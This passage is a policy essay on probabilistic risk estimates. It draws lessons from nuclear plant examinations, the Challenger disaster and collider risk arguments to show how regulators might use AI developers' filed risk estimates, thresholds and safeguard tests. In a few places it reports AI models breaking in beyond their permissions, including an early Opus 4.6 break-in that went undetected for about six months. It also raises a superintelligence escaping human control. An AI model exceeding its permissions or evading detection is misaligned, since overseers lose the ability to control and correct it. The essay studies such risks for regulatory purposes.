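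0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0000045,

or about once in 220,000 years. Engineers call the branching diagram of what can follow the power cut an event tree. They use a fault tree to work backwards from a single failure, such as a generator that won't start, to its possible causes. Adding up all the chains gives a total for the reactor.

The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake disables both 1% of the time, the accident becomes about 12 times more frequent. Analysts call this a common-cause failure, and they find it hard to estimate because it depends on whatever they have overlooked.

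The first big study of this kind began in 1972, when American officials wanted a basis for advising Congress on the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. Some members of Congress criticized the study, especially its executive summary, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

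Lewis's group reported in September 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because it lacked data and partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. The group also concluded that the executive summary described the report poorly and made reactors look safer than the study justified. But it praised the method, saying that the study had worked out the sequence of events in many possible accidents, and that event trees and fault trees were the best tools available wherever there was enough data.

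In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the method to compare designs or rank the possible accidents at a plant, but they couldn't make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

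This distinction was sensible but hard to get across. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, televised within days, told viewers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. Replying to a letter from that same month, the NRC insisted that it had only accepted Lewis's findings, not withdrawn its support for the report.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study had put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance that a core melt would already have happened. One accident is not enough to refute that estimate. It is better evidence for the study's analysis, which had warned that small leaks and human error mattered more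 than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. The accident began with a valve that stuck open and got worse when operators misread the situation.

### Every plant examines itself

In November 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every American nuclear operator to look for weaknesses in its plant that could lead to a severe accident. Operators were to learn which accidents were most likely, get a better idea of the overall probabilities and, if necessary, reduce them. According to *Core damage frequency observations and insights of LWRs based on the IPEs*, they had to report their method, the total probability they estimated, the main accident sequences and any vulnerabilities. This is probably the closest precedent for asking AI developers to file estimates, because the companies whose plants posed the risk estimated it themselves and the public could read the results.

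*Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, reviewed 75 submissions covering 108 reactors. Each submission estimated core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat enough to be damaged. The estimates ranged from roughly one in ten million to a few in ten thousand, a spread of more than a thousandfold among reactors of a few basic types.

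Part of the spread came from real differences between plants. Their backup power, cooling water and ventilation varied a good deal, and the failure of one such system can disable several others. But Camp and colleagues also trace the spread to the analysts' assumptions and the figures they chose for human error. Some operators, for example, assumed that certain pump seals would hold in an accident, and others didn't. A low total could therefore reflect a safer plant or more generous assumptions, and a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell which.

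The weaknesses were much more informative. These examples come from a draft review of the programme that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1996:

| Plant | Weakness | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Kewaunee | Doors between the turbine building and safety equipment would give way in a flood | Change the direction in which the doors swing |
| Calvert Cliffs | Maintenance on one of two steam-driven pumps put both out of action | Add valves so that the other pump can keep running |
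| Hope Creek | Losing ventilation in electrical rooms would eventually cut off power and cooling | Write a procedure for ventilating the rooms another way |
| Millstone 3 | Bolts on the backup generators' oil coolers could fail in an earthquake | Replace the bolts |

None of these operators needed a trustworthy total to see that it should fix the problem. Across the industry, operators identified more than 500 possible improvements. At boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types, about half of the improvements were changes to equipment. By the time they reported, the operators of these reactors had made about 65% of the equipment changes and about 45% of the changes to procedures.

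The NRC let operators decide what counted as a vulnerability. Some used a fixed frequency, such as one in 10,000 per year, and others looked for anything that contributed an unusually large share of the total. Only about a fifth of the operators said outright that they had any vulnerabilities. The operators of about 30% of the plants stated no definition, but they also used the results to look for improvements. An official who read only whether each operator reported a vulnerability would have missed most of what the programme found.

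Operators could still use the totals to judge a repair, by running the same analysis with and without it. At Hope Creek, the new ventilation procedure cut the estimated frequency of core damage by a factor of about a hundred. At Dresden, changing where the emergency pumps drew their water lowered the estimate by about one accident in 50,000 years, as much as the entire frequency the plant reported. Errors in the rest of the analysis partly cancel out in such a comparison, because they affect both figures in the same way.

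The programme's record has gaps. It had no comparison group, and many of the repairs also responded to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule on power failures, so some would have happened anyway. The examinations described in the NRC's *Individual plant examination program* left out fires inside the plant. A later round covered fires and earthquakes, but reviewers checked that operators had used a sound process without trying to verify their results, according to the NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, complained that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards, and that the results were too optimistic.

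The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania reported a frequency far below that of other boiling-water reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) listed it as one of only two plants whose submissions didn't yet meet the intent of the 1988 request. Its owner answered criticism of the analysis by pointing out that the plant had already made most of the improvements that others were still planning. The plant may have been unusually safe and the analysis unusually generous, and the frequency alone couldn't show how much each had lowered it.

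On balance, most of the benefit came from the analysis behind the totals. It probably helped that a high total didn't automatically shut a plant down. An operator who found a weak door had to pay for a door, so honest reporting cost little. For German banks, by contrast, every increase in a risk estimate tied up more capital.

An AI regulator could ask developers for the same kind of examination. Developers would trace the ways their models could contribute to a catastrophe, list the failures that matter most, and report what they have repaired. Anthropic's discovery that its weapons filters weren't running on contractors' conversations was similar to the finding at Kewaunee, and fixing the problem didn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The method will reveal less about an AI model than about a reactor, because engineers know what a pump is for and have records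 of how often pumps fail. It should work best on the safeguards people have built around the model, such as filters, access controls and monitoring.

### One in 100,000 or one in 100

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely they had thought such a disaster was. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

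He collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers disagreed widely, and those who worked for the manufacturer gave the figure closest to the managers'.

Evidence from earlier rockets could have narrowed the gap. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought that a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, that special care might get it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA's officials dismissed such comparisons because the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether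 they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39%. NASA later reconstructed the risk using probabilistic risk assessment and put it at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and around 1 in 90 for the last ones. The engineers' estimate was far closer than the managers', but it still seems to have been about ten times too low for the early flights.

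This gap would have mattered to someone making a decision. A test pilot might accept odds of 1 in 100, but one of the dead was a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Feynman thought the most serious consequence of NASA's optimism was that it had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly. Unlike in the example of the strict regulator, many people would have set a limit that fell between the honest number and the official one.

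But nobody could have worked out from the number what to repair. The fault was in rubber seals in the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, and officials noted that the damage went only a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in a test. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it treated a run of harmless break-ins by its models as evidence that break-ins are harmless.

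He found that the standard for the Shuttle's engines had loosened in the same way. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, the people certifying the engines began to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that standard no engine had failed. An AI regulator should define failure before the results arrive, and preferably not let the developer revise the definition.

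*Big bang, low bar* compares the warnings before *Challenger* with today's warnings about AI. It concedes that the case for AI catastrophe lacks objective probabilities, but treats this as a difference of degree, since the Shuttle's engineers had no large trials to draw on either and officials often have to rely on expert judgement. That is partly fair, but the record of 2,900 rocket flights makes the difference a large one. That record is the main reason Feynman could call the managers' figure a fantasy and not just a minority opinion.

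### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate has a further weakness, even when it comes from careful people with no reason to shade it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability a regulator needs is

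P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the risk if the argument holds, multiplied by the probability that it holds, and the second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the probability that it fails.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The reader's estimate of the risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are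 never retracted.

Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and calculated from this that the risk was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

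After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. They repaired the argument by considering when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion still seems to have been right despite the flawed reasoning. That outcome is common and reassuring, but nobody could have relied on it in advance.

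Physicists published no probability of disaster for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them mentioned a figure below 10^−40 at a conference. A regulator should treat that figure much as it would treat one in a billion, because once the first term is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the second.

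The same applies to a developer that files a very low estimate. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the company's safety argument, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if there is one. Together these give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. Whether the company filed 0.001% or 0.00001%, the regulator's own estimate would stay at about 0.1%, so no decision could depend on the difference. Allowing for a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10%, so a company that admits to a high risk can't dismiss it by saying its argument might be wrong.

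A sceptic can reply that this replaces one invented number with two. This objection has some force, because the regulator has little idea what risk to assume if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit they have the same problem with the collider. They also consider the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to lead to disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. An AI developer can't give that answer, because people have described plausible ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

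The practical advice is to look for several arguments that fail independently. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time, which would reduce the second term in the example above from 0.1% to 0.005%. The arguments have to be independent for the same reason that the reactor's two generators do. Anthropic's arguments about its models' goals and about its monitoring are not independent, because both rely on the claim that the models can't hide. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a second team try to prove that the danger is real, and checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents.

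### Setting a limit

Some industries already have numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the plant's operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

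Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to something like one in 100 million per year. If Evan Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, it would be about 1% per year, or about a million times this limit. Russell thinks that developers should have to show they are below the limit before they proceed, and that it is their problem if they can't.

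No developer could currently show that its system meets Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. If a regulator thought there was one chance in a thousand of a flaw in the developer's argument, the risk of extinction given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000, and there is no way to establish that for a system more capable than its makers. The regulator would therefore refuse every plausible filing, which in practice would ban superintelligence until somebody found a proof of safety. Russell's limit may be ethically right, and it would certainly change what companies do, but a regulator that adopted it would have no use for their estimates.

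Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using the numbers less directly. They want companies and eventually regulators to set limits on risk, but to use these limits to "inform" decisions rather than determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. The NRC gave its staff much the same instruction in 1979, even though it had better data.

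Their main idea is to use the limit on risk to work out a limit on ability, which people can test. Suppose, for illustration, that society will accept a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a city. Suppose also that analysts think 20 groups try each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, for a total of about 2%. A model that raised each group's chance to 0.15% would reach the limit. The company would then look for the test score at which a model gives attackers that much help, and promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. A regulator could check the score without having to trust the company's estimate of the risk. It would still have to trust the analysts who connected the score to the risk, but it could choose them itself and have them do this work before any particular model was waiting for release.

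Deciding how much risk to accept is hard, even in industries that have official limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of such limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly probability of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept only one in 100 billion, a limit 100,000 times stricter. For AI, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still treat choosing criteria and deciding which risks to accept as unsolved problems. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the size of the benefits, so people who expect AI to cure diseases will want a looser limit than people who don't.

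A limit also gives a company an incentive to produce an estimate below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack, so that none can easily steer the total. This should make deliberate manipulation harder, but it does less to correct a shared bias, because the estimates are multiplied together and small distortions compound. If five assessors each halve their honest estimate to favor the company, the total is one thirty-second of what it should be.

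### What a developer could show

A regulator could apply a numerical limit only to the parts of an estimate that testers can measure by repeating a test many times. Suppose it requires that a model's filters let through fewer than one in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. If testers make 30,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it has met the limit, because a filter that failed exactly one time in 10,000 would have let at least one attempt through 95% of the time. Real attackers learn from each attempt and will try things the testers didn't, so the result applies only to attempts like those in the test, though another team can check it.

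A regulator could set similar limits on how often AI agents exceed their permissions, what share of their actions nobody monitors, and how long a company takes to notice a planted violation. Anthropic took about six months to find the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which would have exceeded almost any limit on detection time. These figures describe the safeguards and leave the size of the catastrophe open to debate, as did the examinations of the 1980s and 1990s, when operators counted weak doors and pumps.

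Testers can measure in an experiment how much a model helps an attacker, but somebody has to judge how many attackers there are and what they would do with that help. A regulator can reasonably set a limit on the measured part. But no number of trials on present models would show that the probability of a superintelligence escaping human control was below one in a million, or even below one in a hundred.

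A filed estimate of that last kind could still help a regulator decide where to look first. Expert inspectors are scarce, so an agency with ten models to examine and staff for three could start with the companies that filed the highest estimates. In the example of the 100 companies, every company that reported "high" had a risky model. But 40 of the 50 companies with risky models reported "low", so the agency would have to choose some of its inspections at random.
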